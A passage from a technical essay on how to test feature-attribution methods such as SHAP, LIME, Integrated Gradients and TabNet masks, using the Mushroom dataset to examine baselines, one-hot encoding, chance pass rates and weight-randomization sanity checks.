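*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right for every purpose. Lundberg and Lee, whose definition started the dispute, are among the coauthors. The paper recommends interventional scores for understanding a particular model and conditional scores for using a model to learn about the world.

Their example of the first purpose is an applicant refused a loan who wants to know what to change. They trained a linear model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict who would fail to repay. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. They explain that this follows from the arithmetic, because in a linear model a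 feature's interventional score is exactly the change caused by setting that feature to its average. The experiment illustrates why the score is useful for this purpose, but the opposite result was never likely. Real applicants may also be unable to change one feature without affecting others.

The second example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, created an artificial drug response by summing their activity and adding noise, and fitted a lasso. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. This is useful to a biologist choosing which genes to test next, but it violates the Dummy axiom, which requires that features the model doesn't use get no credit.

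Like the conditional version, a change of model can spread credit among correlated features. When Chen, Janizek and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among such features, interventional scores also recovered more of the genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. In the mushroom data, a low score for odor may likewise come from a model that spreads its weight, an attribution method that spreads credit, or both.

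Kumar and colleagues are less satisfied with choosing by purpose and call the decision a "catch-22". Conditional scores require someone to model how all the features are related and decide which ones count, while interventional scores depend on how the model treats inputs unlike those it learned from. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the choice as still debated.

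*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a possible compromise by splitting each score into an effect of the model and an effect of the dependence between features. Reporting both effects for the foul mushroom would make clear that none of the spore print's 0.252 comes from the model. This still wouldn't produce a single correct share, because the reader would have to decide whether the dependence effect counts as importance.

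People who evaluate explanation methods face the same decision as people who use them. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) include both versions in their measures of explanation quality and recommend choosing between them according to the application. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that every method of this kind relies on such assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

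Choosing the standard by the method's purpose seems right, provided the choice comes before the test. LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are meant to explain a model's predictions, so fidelity to the model is the fairer standard for them. By that standard, the edibility rules alone can't determine odor's correct share of the importance, because that share depends on the model.

### Odor's rank and odor's percentage

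An evaluator can reasonably expect odor at or near the top of a global ranking. Odor ranks above the spore print under every definition applied to the original two columns, and in both versions of the Shapley calculation for the foul mushroom. Of all 22 attributes, it also adds the most correct labels on its own (3,796), followed by the spore print (2,844) and gill color (2,332). Trained models usually rely on odor as well. But it can rank lower for a single mushroom, or when the table contains a close substitute.

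The percentages are much less stable. The attributes' separate improvements add up to 29,004 correct labels if a missing stalk root counts as its own value. Odor's share of this total is 13%, whereas TabNet gave it 43%. By this definition, a method that gave odor 25% would be closer to the truth than TabNet.

Measuring the accuracy lost when an attribute is removed gives no usable figure for odor's share. The letter's rules and the tutorial's rules have only odor and spore print in common. Removing any one of the other 20 attributes leaves at least one of the two rule sets intact, so perfect accuracy is still possible and the loss is zero. Odor and spore print must therefore share all the importance. If perfect accuracy is also possible after removing either one alone, every loss is zero and the shares are undefined.

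Judging a method by its fidelity to the model gives no reason to prefer 43% either. Interventional Shapley values give odor 100% for the odor-only model, so 43% would be far too low. In Ustun and Rudin's ridge regression, the average score was 0.85 for odor and 0.64 for gill size. Odor's share would be 57% if these were the only two attributes, and including the others can only reduce it. For a model like that, a share below 30% might well be correct.

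The mushroom rule can count against a method that ranks odor near the bottom for a model known to rely on it. It can't show that 43% is a better share for odor than 30%, because that would require a definition of importance and the correct share under that definition for each of the two networks.

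## What sparse categorical data does to the scores

Most attribution methods work on numbers, but a mushroom's odor and gill color are categories. The usual way to convert them is one-hot encoding, which replaces each attribute with one 0/1 column per possible value. A foul-smelling mushroom has a 1 in the column "odor = foul" and a 0 in the other eight odor columns. Papers usually describe this step in one line, but it can determine which attributes are able to get a score at all.

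### Two kinds of sparsity

One-hot encoding the value lists in *Mushroom Database* produces 126 columns if a missing stalk root counts as a value. Each mushroom has one value for each of the 22 attributes, so its row contains 22 ones and 104 zeros, and about 83% of the encoded table is zero. The width varies because some programs create columns only for values that occur in the data. Ibrahim and colleagues report 128 inputs and 23 attributes. Encoding the label along with the attributes would produce both numbers, but a network given the label as an input should have done better than 99%. It is more likely that 128 is the size they chose for a layer.

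The table also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of values. Multiplying the number of values listed for each of the 22 features gives about $1.6\times10^{15}$ combinations, or 200 billion for each row. Counting only the values that occur in the data lowers the total to about 120 trillion, which is still about 15 billion per row. The rows are also unevenly spread across these combinations, since they all describe 23 species.

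The zeros in the table mainly affect methods that compare a mushroom with a baseline. The gaps in coverage affect any method that alters the mushroom, because the model then has to classify something it could not have learned about. In a neural network, each training step changes an input's weights in proportion to the input's value. No mushroom in the data has a universal veil, so the weights on that column keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. If an attribution method sets the column to 1, the model's output depends partly on those random values. The weights for green and purple caps get only slightly more training, since each column has 16 ones according to *New Approach to Clustering Random Attributes*.

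### Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each column's average gradient by $(x_i-x'_i)$, the difference between the mushroom and the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, this factor is zero wherever the mushroom has a 0, so 104 of the 126 columns score exactly zero whatever the network has learned. These zeros can make the method appear to have correctly identified irrelevant columns, even though they follow from the multiplication alone. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the same effect in photographs, where a black baseline keeps dark objects from showing up in the explanation.

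This is a problem when the absence of a feature affects the prediction. A network may classify an odorless mushroom as edible partly because it doesn't smell foul. The foul column can't get any credit for that. Only the "odor = none" column can, and only if the network uses it.

Two simple models show how much this can matter. One adds up the six bad-odor columns, and the other starts at 1 and subtracts the three good-odor columns:

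$$f_{\text{bad}}(x)=x_{\text{foul}}+x_{\text{fishy}}+x_{\text{spicy}}+x_{\text{pungent}}+x_{\text{creosote}}+x_{\text{musty}},$$

$$f_{\text{good}}(x)=1-x_{\text{almond}}-x_{\text{anise}}-x_{\text{none}}.$$

Every real mushroom has exactly one odor, so both models give it the same output, 1 for a bad odor and 0 otherwise. But their feature-importance scores are quite different with the all-zero baseline.

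| Mushroom | Odor's score in $f_{\text{bad}}$ | Odor's score in $f_{\text{good}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Foul | +1, from "foul" | 0 |
| Odorless | 0 | −1, from "none" |

For the foul mushroom, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to odor in $f_{\text{bad}}$ and gives odor a score of zero in $f_{\text{good}}$. The scores differ because of the baseline, an all-zero row. That row isn't a possible mushroom, because it has no value for odor, not even "none". $f_{\text{bad}}$ outputs 0 for it and $f_{\text{good}}$ outputs 1. Integrated Gradients explains the change from the baseline output, and $f_{\text{good}}$ also outputs 1 for the foul mushroom, so there is no change to attribute.

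Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" because the path from it begins outside the data, where training doesn't constrain the gradients. With one-hot columns, only the end of the path represents a real mushroom. Halfway along, the 22 columns that equal 1 for that mushroom are all at 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero baseline for text, even though it isn't a valid input there either. They reason that a text network learns a list of numbers for each word, and training tends to shrink the numbers for unimportant words toward zero. This reasoning doesn't apply to one-hot columns, which are fixed before training. In the data, a zero in the foul column means that the mushroom doesn't smell foul, but in the baseline the same zero is meant to show that the odor is unknown. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural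 Networks* (2017) points out this ambiguity for baselines in general.

With an all-zero baseline, even a constant feature can get a nonzero score. The column for a partial veil is 1 in every row, so it differs from the baseline for every mushroom. If the baseline were a real mushroom, this column's score would have to be zero.

### Other baselines

Using a real mushroom as the baseline also makes the two odor models agree on odor's total score. If the baseline is an odorless mushroom, the foul mushroom gets +1 from the foul column under $f_{\text{bad}}$ and +1 from the "none" column under $f_{\text{good}}$.

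The drawback is that the scores depend on which mushroom one picks as the baseline. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), a particle physics paper, notes that the method cannot assign importance to values that the input and the baseline share. The two example rows from Hackage share 15 of their 22 values, so with the edible one as the baseline, those 15 attributes would all score zero for the poisonous one. An odorless baseline likewise gives odor a score of zero for every odorless mushroom.

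Averaging over many baselines reduces this dependence. The SmoothTaylor paper considers random-noise baselines but notes that noise is also unlike any real input. It suggests that a baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data may not exist. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) describes methods that average over real rows instead, which brings the scores close to Shapley values but takes more computation. For both odor models, averaging over the whole mushroom table would give odor a score of 0.533 for a foul mushroom, the same as its interventional Shapley value.

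Ibrahim and colleagues chose a baseline with a nearly even output, which has an advantage over the near-zero output that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. If the baseline and an edible mushroom both have outputs near zero, the scores must sum to about zero, and GAM would calculate shares from numbers that mostly cancel out. But many inputs can produce an even output, so this criterion doesn't determine a single baseline. An accurate network also probably gives outputs near zero or one for most real mushrooms, so an input with an even output is likely to be unusual.

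Ibrahim and colleagues report that the top mushroom attributes "did vary slightly in weight and rank" with the baseline, but they give no figures. The effect was much larger on their artificial data, where they call the attributions "extremely sensitive" to the baseline. Those data had two features, A and B. Half of the 2,000 test points depended only on A and half only on B, so a correct method should have produced two groups of 1,000. GAM produced groups of 953 and 1,047 with LIME, but 610 and 1,390 with Integrated Gradients and a baseline they had found by searching for a neutral output. At least 390 points that depended on A therefore ended up in a group whose typical explanation gave B 99% of the importance. With DeepLIFT, both the group sizes and the importances varied greatly.

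These results are in the paper's appendix. The artificial-data test in the main text uses LIME, and the mushroom test also uses Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The researchers could see the errors on the artificial data because they knew the right groups, but they had no such check for the mushrooms.

### Mushrooms that could not exist

LIME needs no baseline, but it runs many altered copies of a mushroom through the model. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME's program for tables alters one-hot columns independently. In census data, this creates people with two occupations or none. If a program draws each of the nine odor columns separately, using its frequency in the mushroom table, only 44% of the copies have exactly one odor value. About 31% have a zero in all nine columns, and 25% have two or more odor values. Other attributes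 can also end up with several values or none.

The two odor models' outputs differ on many of these copies. LIME would give the foul column a coefficient of about 1 for $f_{\text{bad}}$ and about 0 for $f_{\text{good}}$, even though the models' outputs match on every real mushroom.

A user can avoid this by telling LIME which columns belong together, so it replaces the whole attribute at once. Patel calls this "a mitigation and not a solution" because LIME still draws each attribute independently. In the mushroom data, about 9% of fully resampled copies would then have both buff gills and no odor. At most 1.5% of the real rows, the 120 odorless poisonous mushrooms, have both.

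Such copies are still useful, because breaking the link between two redundant features is the only way to find out which one a model responds to. But a flexible model's output on these copies may reflect neither feature, because nothing in training constrained it. Patel also cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can exploit this to make a biased model's LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

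SHAP's general-purpose program, which fills in unknown values from background rows, has similar problems. Users can save time by replacing the background rows with a few averaged ones, but Patel kept 40 real rows. Averaging category codes can produce a fraction that matches no category, so the encoded row would have no occupation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the encoding step as part of the model, so that SHAP can only change whole attributes. This prevents SHAP from creating a mushroom with two odors, but it can still create one with an unlikely combination of attributes.

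Permutation importance also depends on whether one shuffles single columns or whole attributes. Shuffling only the foul column would leave about 1,586 mushrooms with no odor value and give another 1,586 two odors, making 39% of the rows impossible. It would lower accuracy by about 33 percentage points for the model that adds up bad odors, but not at all for the one that checks for good odors. Shuffling odor as a whole lowers both models' accuracy by about 48 points. This still creates some rows unlike any in the data. For example, all 72 mushrooms with green spores are odorless, but about 57% of them would have an odor after shuffling.

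### From columns back to attributes

A method that scores 126 columns must still combine the scores of the odor columns into one score for odor. That score depends on whether the sum is signed or absolute, as the interventional Shapley values for a foul-smelling mushroom show. Both models are linear, so each column's score is its weight times the difference between the mushroom's value in that column and the column's average over the table.

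| Odor columns | $f_{\text{bad}}$ | $f_{\text{good}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Foul | +0.734 | 0 |
| The five other bad odors together | −0.201 | 0 |
| Almond, anise and none together | 0 | +0.533 |
| **Signed sum** | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| **Sum of absolute values** | 0.935 | 0.533 |

The foul column is the most important in the first model and irrelevant in the second. The signed sum is 0.533 in both, the same as the score for odor as a single attribute. The absolute sum overstates odor by about 76% in the first model because it counts the small negative scores as importance. The absolute sum will also tend to favor attributes with many values, such as gill color with its twelve columns.

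Ibrahim and colleagues don't say which kind of sum they used for odor, but signed sums are common. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) adds up the scores of the columns for a person's race, and Koenen and Wright do the same for their categorical features. But a signed sum can also be wrong. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) that the Shapley value of a categorical attribute generally differs from the sum of its columns' values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the belief that these values should be added up "a common misconception".

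The reason is that splitting an attribute into columns changes the number of orders to average over. Take the foul mushroom with a chocolate spore print, for which the conditional Shapley values were 0.281 for odor and 0.252 for the spore print. Suppose the table recorded odor only as bad or not bad and encoded it in two columns. Either column reveals the other, so the spore print adds information only if it comes before both. This happens in a third of the orders instead of half:

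$$\phi_{\text{spore}}=\tfrac13(0.971-0.467)=0.168, \qquad \phi_{\text{odor columns}}=0.533-0.168=0.365.$$

Odor's share rises from 53% to 69% even though the model, the mushroom and the information in the table stay the same. Amoukou and colleagues solve this by adding or removing all of an attribute's columns together, which restores the original 0.281.

They also measured the error in an example with three numerical features and one categorical feature. The sign of a score was often wrong, and it could change between one-hot encoding and dummy encoding, which leaves out one of the columns. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new observations, and dummy encoding did worse.

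### Measured effects of encoding

Koenen and Wright ran the most direct experiment on how categorical encoding affects neural-network explanations. They generated data with 12 independent categorical features of equal strength, each with either 4 or 12 values, and trained networks on four encodings: one-hot, dummy, label (which numbers the categories), and binary (which writes those numbers in binary, with one column per digit). They repeated every setting 200 times and measured how closely each method's scores for a feature correlated with that feature's true effect across 1,000 test cases.

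Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods did well with the common encodings. Label encoding made the methods with a zero baseline less accurate and less stable, but using each feature's average as the baseline largely corrected this. Plain gradients did badly, sometimes with negative correlations. Koenen and Wright recommend one-hot encoding for categorical features.

Some of one-hot encoding's advantage may come from better models. With 12 values per feature, the networks explained 48% of the variance in the outcome with one-hot encoding, compared with 37% to 42% with the other encodings. If a network has learned less of the true effect, even a perfect explanation of the network will correlate less with that effect.

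The correlation measure can't detect the problem shown by the two odor models, so the good results with zero baselines don't contradict that example. With a zero baseline, $f_{\text{bad}}$ gives odor a score of 1 for bad odors and 0 for good ones, while $f_{\text{good}}$ gives it 0 for bad odors and −1 for good ones. The two sets of scores differ only by a constant, so both correlate perfectly with the true effect. Yet odor's share for a foul mushroom is 100% under one model and zero under the other. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their measure ignores such shifts and attribute much of the disagreement between methods to different baselines.

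Another experiment tested only whether the methods could separate ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones. Plain gradients did this almost perfectly for categorical features, despite failing in the first experiment. A method can therefore be good at finding which features matter but bad at measuring how much they contribute to a prediction. Checking only whether odor ranks high doesn't show whether a method measures those contributions accurately.

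The simulated features were independent and had additive effects. Mushroom attributes overlap heavily, so the favorable results for one-hot encoding may not apply to the Mushrooms dataset.

In a more recent study, Patel changed how a numerical feature was represented by grouping people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges before passing them to a random forest already trained on census data. Patel first measured how much the scores varied when the same explanation was rerun. After grouping, SHAP's score for age changed by more than this rerun variation in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, yet between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP's score for age without a change of class. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. The study covered only one model and 120 people, but it suggests that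 odor's rank may be more stable than its percentage when the representation changes.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

The clustering of rows around a few species also affects what test accuracy can show about a model. In *ROCK*, Guha and colleagues (2000) grouped the mushrooms with an algorithm for categorical data that treats two rows as neighbors if they are similar enough, and merges groups whose members have neighbors in common. They asked for 20 clusters, but the algorithm stopped at 21 because no two clusters had members with neighbors in common. All but one cluster contained only edible or only poisonous mushrooms. The clusters ranged from 8 to 1,728 rows, so Wagner and colleagues' average of 353 rows per species is far from typical.

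The clusters are probably species, or nearly so. Almost all of their sizes are products of twos and threes, such as 48, 96, 288 and 1,728. Listing every combination of the alternatives in a species' description, for example two cap shapes, three colors and two habitats, would produce sizes like these.

The poisonous clusters also match the counts behind Duch's rules remarkably well.

| Mushrooms | Rows | Poisonous rows in matching clusters |
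|---|---|---|
| Pungent odor | 256 | 256 |
| Creosote odor | 192 | 192 |
| Musty odor | 36 | 36 |
| Foul, fishy or spicy odor | 3,312 | 1,728 + 1,296 + 288 |
| Newly caught by rule 2 (green spores) | 72 | 72 |
| Newly caught by rule 3 | 40 | 32 + 8 |
| Newly caught by rule 4 | 8 | 8 |

So many exact matches in size are unlikely to be a coincidence, though they don't prove that these are the same rows. If they are, rules 2 and 4 each pick out a single group and rule 3 picks out two, which makes these rules closer to descriptions of particular species than to general signs of poison.

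A random split puts rows from the same cluster in both the training set and the test set. Suppose the eight rows of the smallest clusters are all the combinations of three two-way choices. Each row then has three near-copies that differ from it in one attribute. If 80% of the table goes into the training set, the chance that all three near-copies of a row land in the test set is about 0.8%. The chance that a whole cluster of eight does is about one in 390,000. Rows in larger clusters have even more near-copies.

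A program could get almost every test mushroom right by copying the label of the most similar training row, without learning any rule. TabNet's perfect test accuracy shows that it can classify new variations on familiar species. That accuracy is much weaker evidence that TabNet learned the odor rule, because any set of attributes that identifies the species would work equally well.

Wagner and colleagues may have run the harder version of this test by accident. In five-fold cross-validation, the results of all their classifiers varied more on the 1987 data than on their own larger dataset. They suggest that dataset size may explain this. Another possibility is that their program split the file into consecutive blocks without shuffling it. If similar rows are next to each other in the file, some blocks would contain species that were rare or missing in the training data.

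Researchers could run the harder test by holding out one of the 21 clusters at a time. Holding out the 36 musty mushrooms would be especially informative, because no training row would then have a musty odor. A network trained to detect poisonous mushrooms by adding up bad odors would have no trained weight for "musty" and might well classify these mushrooms as edible, while one trained to detect edible mushrooms by almond, anise or no odor would classify them as poisonous.

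## How easily a method can pass

A test of attribution methods is useful only if bad methods usually fail it. On the mushroom data, a bad method could rank odor highly by luck, or by measuring how well each attribute predicts the label without using the model.

### Chance levels

A method that ranks the 22 attributes at random is equally likely to put odor in any position. It would therefore pass a test that requires odor in the top three with a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%, and a test that requires odor in the top five with a probability of 5/22, or 22.7%.

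Ibrahim and colleagues also compared whole lists, and found that seven of the top ten attributes matched XGBoost's on average. Two random top-ten lists share 10 × 10/22 = 4.5 attributes on average. The probability that they share exactly $k$ is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{12}{10-k}}{\binom{22}{10}},$$

where the numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ attributes from the reference list and the other $10-k$ from the 12 outside it. Adding up the cases from seven to ten gives 29,491/646,646, or 4.6%.

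| Criterion | Chance that a random ranking meets it |
|---|---|
| Odor comes first | 4.5% |
| Odor is in the top three | 13.6% |
| Odor is in the top five | 22.7% |
| Odor and spore-print color are both in the top five | 4.3% |
| At least one of the letter's six attributes is in the top three | 63.6% |
| At least three of the letter's six attributes are in the top five | 10.0% |
| At least seven of the top ten match a reference list | 4.6% |

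An evaluator who accepts any attribute from Duch's letter would pass almost two thirds of random rankings. In every group, DeepLIFT's top five included at least three of the letter's attributes (odor, habitat and spore-print color). A single random ranking would have at least three of the letter's attributes in its top five 10% of the time.

These figures are for one attempt. If a developer tries five settings and each produces an unrelated random ranking, the chance that at least one puts odor in the top three is $1-(19/22)^5$, or 52%.

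Agreement between methods adds less evidence when the methods are similar. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME all placed odor in their top five, which three independent random rankings would do only 1.2% of the time. But the three methods explained the same network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both approximate the input multiplied by the gradient. If those two count as one trial, the chance rises to 5.2%. If all three methods always gave the same ranking, it would be 22.7%.

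The comparison with XGBoost has the same problem. Three independent random lists would average seven or more matches only about 0.03% of the time. But the lists for GAM's three groups already had seven or eight attributes in common, so the right figure is probably between 0.03% and 4.6%. Luck is still unlikely to explain the published results as a whole.

### Rankings that never consult a model

A more realistic bad method would score each attribute by its relation to the label. Information gain, a standard measure of this kind, is the reduction in uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known:

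$$\text{gain}=H-\sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}H_v.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the labels in bits, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all labels are the same. $H_v$ is the label entropy among the $n_v$ rows with value $v$, and $n$ is the total number of rows.

With 4,208 edible and 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, the entropy starts at 0.999 bits. Every odor except "none" settles the label completely. The odorless group has 3,528 rows, of which 120 are poisonous, and its entropy is 0.214 bits. The gain for odor is therefore

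$$0.999-\frac{3528}{8124}\times 0.214=0.906,$$

or about 91% of the uncertainty. The same counts give a correlation of −0.78556 between having no odor and being poisonous, which matches the figure in *mushroom classification* (2018), a post on a personal website.

The same calculation gives 0.481 for spore-print color and 0.417 for gill color, the next two attributes. Together with the first attribute, these are the top three that Chen and colleagues listed for both LightGBM and the gradient boosting tree. Information gain would thus pass as an explanation of either model, although calculating it involves neither model. It would also meet the standard in *DOFEN*, which counted a close match with the top attributes of tree-based models as a success.

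Other scores of this kind also pass. The 2018 post ranks 112 binary columns by the size of their correlation with the label, and the top two are "no odor" and "foul odor".

The causal ranking in *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity*, which put cap surface almost level with odor, is a less pure example. The scores come from a decision tree grown on the data, so they examine no other model, although they do describe the tree. An attribute's strength before rescaling is

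$$s_j=\sum_i a_{ij}\,2^{-d_i},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if attribute $j$ splits node $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the node's depth. The split at the top counts 1 and each of the two below it counts one half, so an attribute that makes both of the lower splits scores as much as the one at the top. This may be how cap surface came so close to odor, even though its information gain is only 0.029, about a thirtieth of odor's.

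This measure of causation ranked odor first in the Mushrooms dataset but did poorly on a harder test. On 104 real pairs of variables for which the cause is known, it picked the right direction 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. It did much better on simulated time series.

### Randomizing the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that information gain would fail. The evaluator replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and runs the attribution method again. The randomized network has learned nothing about the task, so a method that explains the network should give different scores. Information gain would give odor a score of 0.906 both times.

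"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods on image classifiers by randomizing the weights one layer after another, from the output back to the input. Plain gradients changed a lot. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its pictures looked plausible throughout and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

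Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels similarly before and after randomization when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. They explain that the method multiplies by the input, so the input's own pattern dominates the result, especially if most of the input is zero.

One-hot mushrooms are mostly zero too, and the effect on them can be calculated. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to the same 104 of the 126 columns whatever the weights are. Suppose the other 22 columns have nonzero scores, and their order in the random network has nothing to do with their order in the trained one. When we rank the columns by absolute score, the 104 zeros tie at rank 52.5 and the rest take ranks 105 to 126, with a mean of 115.5. The mean of all the ranks is 63.5, and the ranks of the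 22 nonzero columns have a sum of squares of 885.5 around their own mean. The expected Spearman correlation is then

$$\frac{104(52.5-63.5)^2+22(115.5-63.5)^2}{104(52.5-63.5)^2+22(115.5-63.5)^2+885.5}=\frac{72072}{72957.5}=0.988.$$

Two unrelated explanations would look almost identical. Even if the random network reversed the order of the 22 columns, the correlation would fall only to 0.976. An evaluator can avoid this by combining the columns into 22 attribute scores before comparing explanations. Unrelated explanations then have an expected correlation of zero.

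Adebayo and colleagues also tried shuffling the labels and training a new network on them. Information gain would pass this second check, because odor's gain would fall from 0.906 to about 0.001 bits when calculated from the shuffled labels. Only the check on the weights shows that the score does not depend on the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing each finding with what the same method finds in randomized networks. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. Neither of the two main mushroom tests included such a comparison, but it would be easy to add. An evaluator could calculate odor's importance share in the trained network and in 20 networks of the same design with random weights. If the trained network's share is the largest of the 21, the probability of that happening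 by chance is 1/21, or 4.8%.

This comparison is also fairer than assuming that every attribute has an equal chance. In a linear model with random weights and the average row as the baseline, an attribute's typical score grows with the square root of the chance that two random mushrooms differ in it. That chance is 72% for odor and zero for veil-type. Even in an untrained model, odor would probably reach the top three somewhat more often than the 13.6% of the time that equal chances would give.

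Failing the weight-randomization check doesn't prove that a method is bad. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Researchers still use the check with some changes. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one of the original similarity measures because patterns in the input can survive randomization and keep the similarity misleadingly high.

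*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) randomized a network trained on tabular wine-quality data. It also explained the original network twice to see how much the scores vary through sampling alone. LIME and approximate SHAP scores for the Mushrooms dataset would need the same check.

Passing the check shows only that the scores depend on the network's weights, so a method that output those weights in scrambled order would also pass.

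### Veil-type as a negative control

A negative control is a feature known to carry no information, so a sound measure of information should score it at zero. Veil-type is a natural one because every mushroom in the table has a partial veil. Grouping the rows by veil-type puts them all in one group, so the feature's information gain is exactly zero.

All but one of the masks in *InterpreTabNet* nevertheless highlighted veil-type, and GPT-4's commentary on them described it as crucial. For the remaining mask, GPT-4 suggested "a possible correlation with other selected features". Veil-type never varies, so it cannot correlate with anything, and both remarks are wrong about the data regardless of how the network used the column.

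One possible explanation is that the column names are wrong, as the numbering suggests. But suppose they are right. A defender could reply that a mask is meant to show what the network attends to, and a network may well attend to a useless input. This is a reasonable reply, and the arithmetic allows it. Let $M(x)$ be the mask's weight on veil-type for mushroom $x$, and let $c$ be the number that represents a partial veil inside the network. The column then passes on

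$$M(x)\cdot c.$$

If $c$ is zero, the product is zero, however much weight the mask gives the column. If $c$ isn't zero, the product can differ between mushrooms even though the veil doesn't, because the network calculates $M(x)$ from other attributes, and any information in the product comes from those attributes. The mask may also give the column weight simply because the weights for each mushroom must sum to 1, and a step that needs little input could put its spare weight on a column where it does no harm.

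In all these cases the mask could accurately reflect the network's weights, and the mistake would be treating a large weight as evidence of importance. Changing $c$ and checking whether the predictions change would show whether the network depends on the veil-type column. Retraining without the column would show whether the network needs it.

*InterpreTabNet* considers whether forcing the masks to differ might bring in features that contribute nothing. It responds that, with only two steps, the original TabNet used every feature while the new network selected a few clear ones. This shows that the new masks are sparse, but a sparse mask can still highlight the wrong columns. The mushroom data allowed a more direct check, and there the published account names the one attribute that cannot help.

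The network's low accuracy is another reason to doubt the masks. It would misclassify about 27 of the roughly 812 test mushrooms, compared with about 12 for the odor-only rule.

People may not notice such problems by looking. In a survey for the same paper, 13 of 20 graduate students chose InterpreTabNet's figure as the best way to find the important features. The students had no correct answer to check the figures against, so their choice is better evidence that the masks are readable than that they are right. The paper's tests on synthetic data are stronger evidence for the masks because the relevant features were known. The network did better than existing methods on four of the six synthetic datasets.

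Veil-type is a poor control for some other methods because they cannot fail it. Shuffling a constant column changes nothing, so its permutation importance is zero for every model. SHAP also gives it zero if the background rows come from the table, since the replacement value is always the same. Integrated Gradients can fail with an all-zero baseline, and attention masks can fail because their weights need not reflect whether a column varies.

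### How much a pass or a fail counts

Suppose a sound method puts odor in the top three for 95% of ordinary trained models. A random ranking does so 13.6% of the time, so the sound method is about seven times as likely to pass. Information gain passes every time, so a pass doesn't help distinguish a sound method from one that uses only the data.

If the model relies on odor, a fail is more informative than a pass. A random ranking would fail 86.4% of the time and a sound method 5%, which makes a fail about 17 times as likely from a random ranking. A fail is therefore a good reason to look for a fault in the method or the code.

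Because odor is so dominant, the test also misses several kinds of error. For example, a method that handled interactions between attributes badly could still look excellent, because only 0.6% of the table needs the rules in Duch's letter that combine attributes.

The test doesn't check the sign of the scores either. GAM takes absolute values and TabNet's masks cannot be negative, so a method that treated a foul smell as evidence that a mushroom is edible would give odor the same rank. The experiments with random weights suggest that ignoring the sign discards useful information, since the randomization could be detected from the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores but not from their sizes.

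A high rank also does not show that the size of a score is right. If the correct shares for odor and two other attributes were 90%, 9% and 1%, a method that reported their square roots, rescaled to sum to 100%, would give odor only 70% but leave the order unchanged. The published shares for odor range from 13% to 72%, and both pass a test that only requires odor to rank in the top three.

Finally, once odor is ranked first, the other 21 attributes can follow in about $5\times10^{19}$ different orders. All of them pass a test that checks only whether odor is first, even those that put cap surface second. An evaluator could delete the odor column and train a new network, which would have to rely on the other attributes. But many of these are redundant, and the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which ones the new network had learned to use.

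## Tests in which the right answer is built in

An evaluator can avoid this problem by building the right answer into the data, the model, or both. Researchers have tried artificial data, real data with a planted feature, models made by adding up simple parts, and networks whose weights they set by hand.

### Artificial data with known relevant features

Two of the papers that relied on odor also include a stricter test. Arık and Pfister trained TabNet on six artificial datasets, which they credit to *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018). In the dataset called Syn2, the output depends only on features 3 to 6. In Syn4, feature 11 determines whether a row's output depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6, so a correct explanation has to change from row to row.

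TabNet's masks gave almost no weight to the irrelevant features in either dataset, and in Syn4 they picked out the switch. The network also seems to have learned Syn4 about as well as it could. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, was 0.776, compared with 0.774 for a network given only the relevant features. But the masks shown in the paper come from other networks, trained on 10 million rows instead of 10,000 because this made the masks sharper. *Trompt* repeats the test with 100,000 rows, although it describes the setup as identical to TabNet's, and judges the result by eye from 20 test rows.

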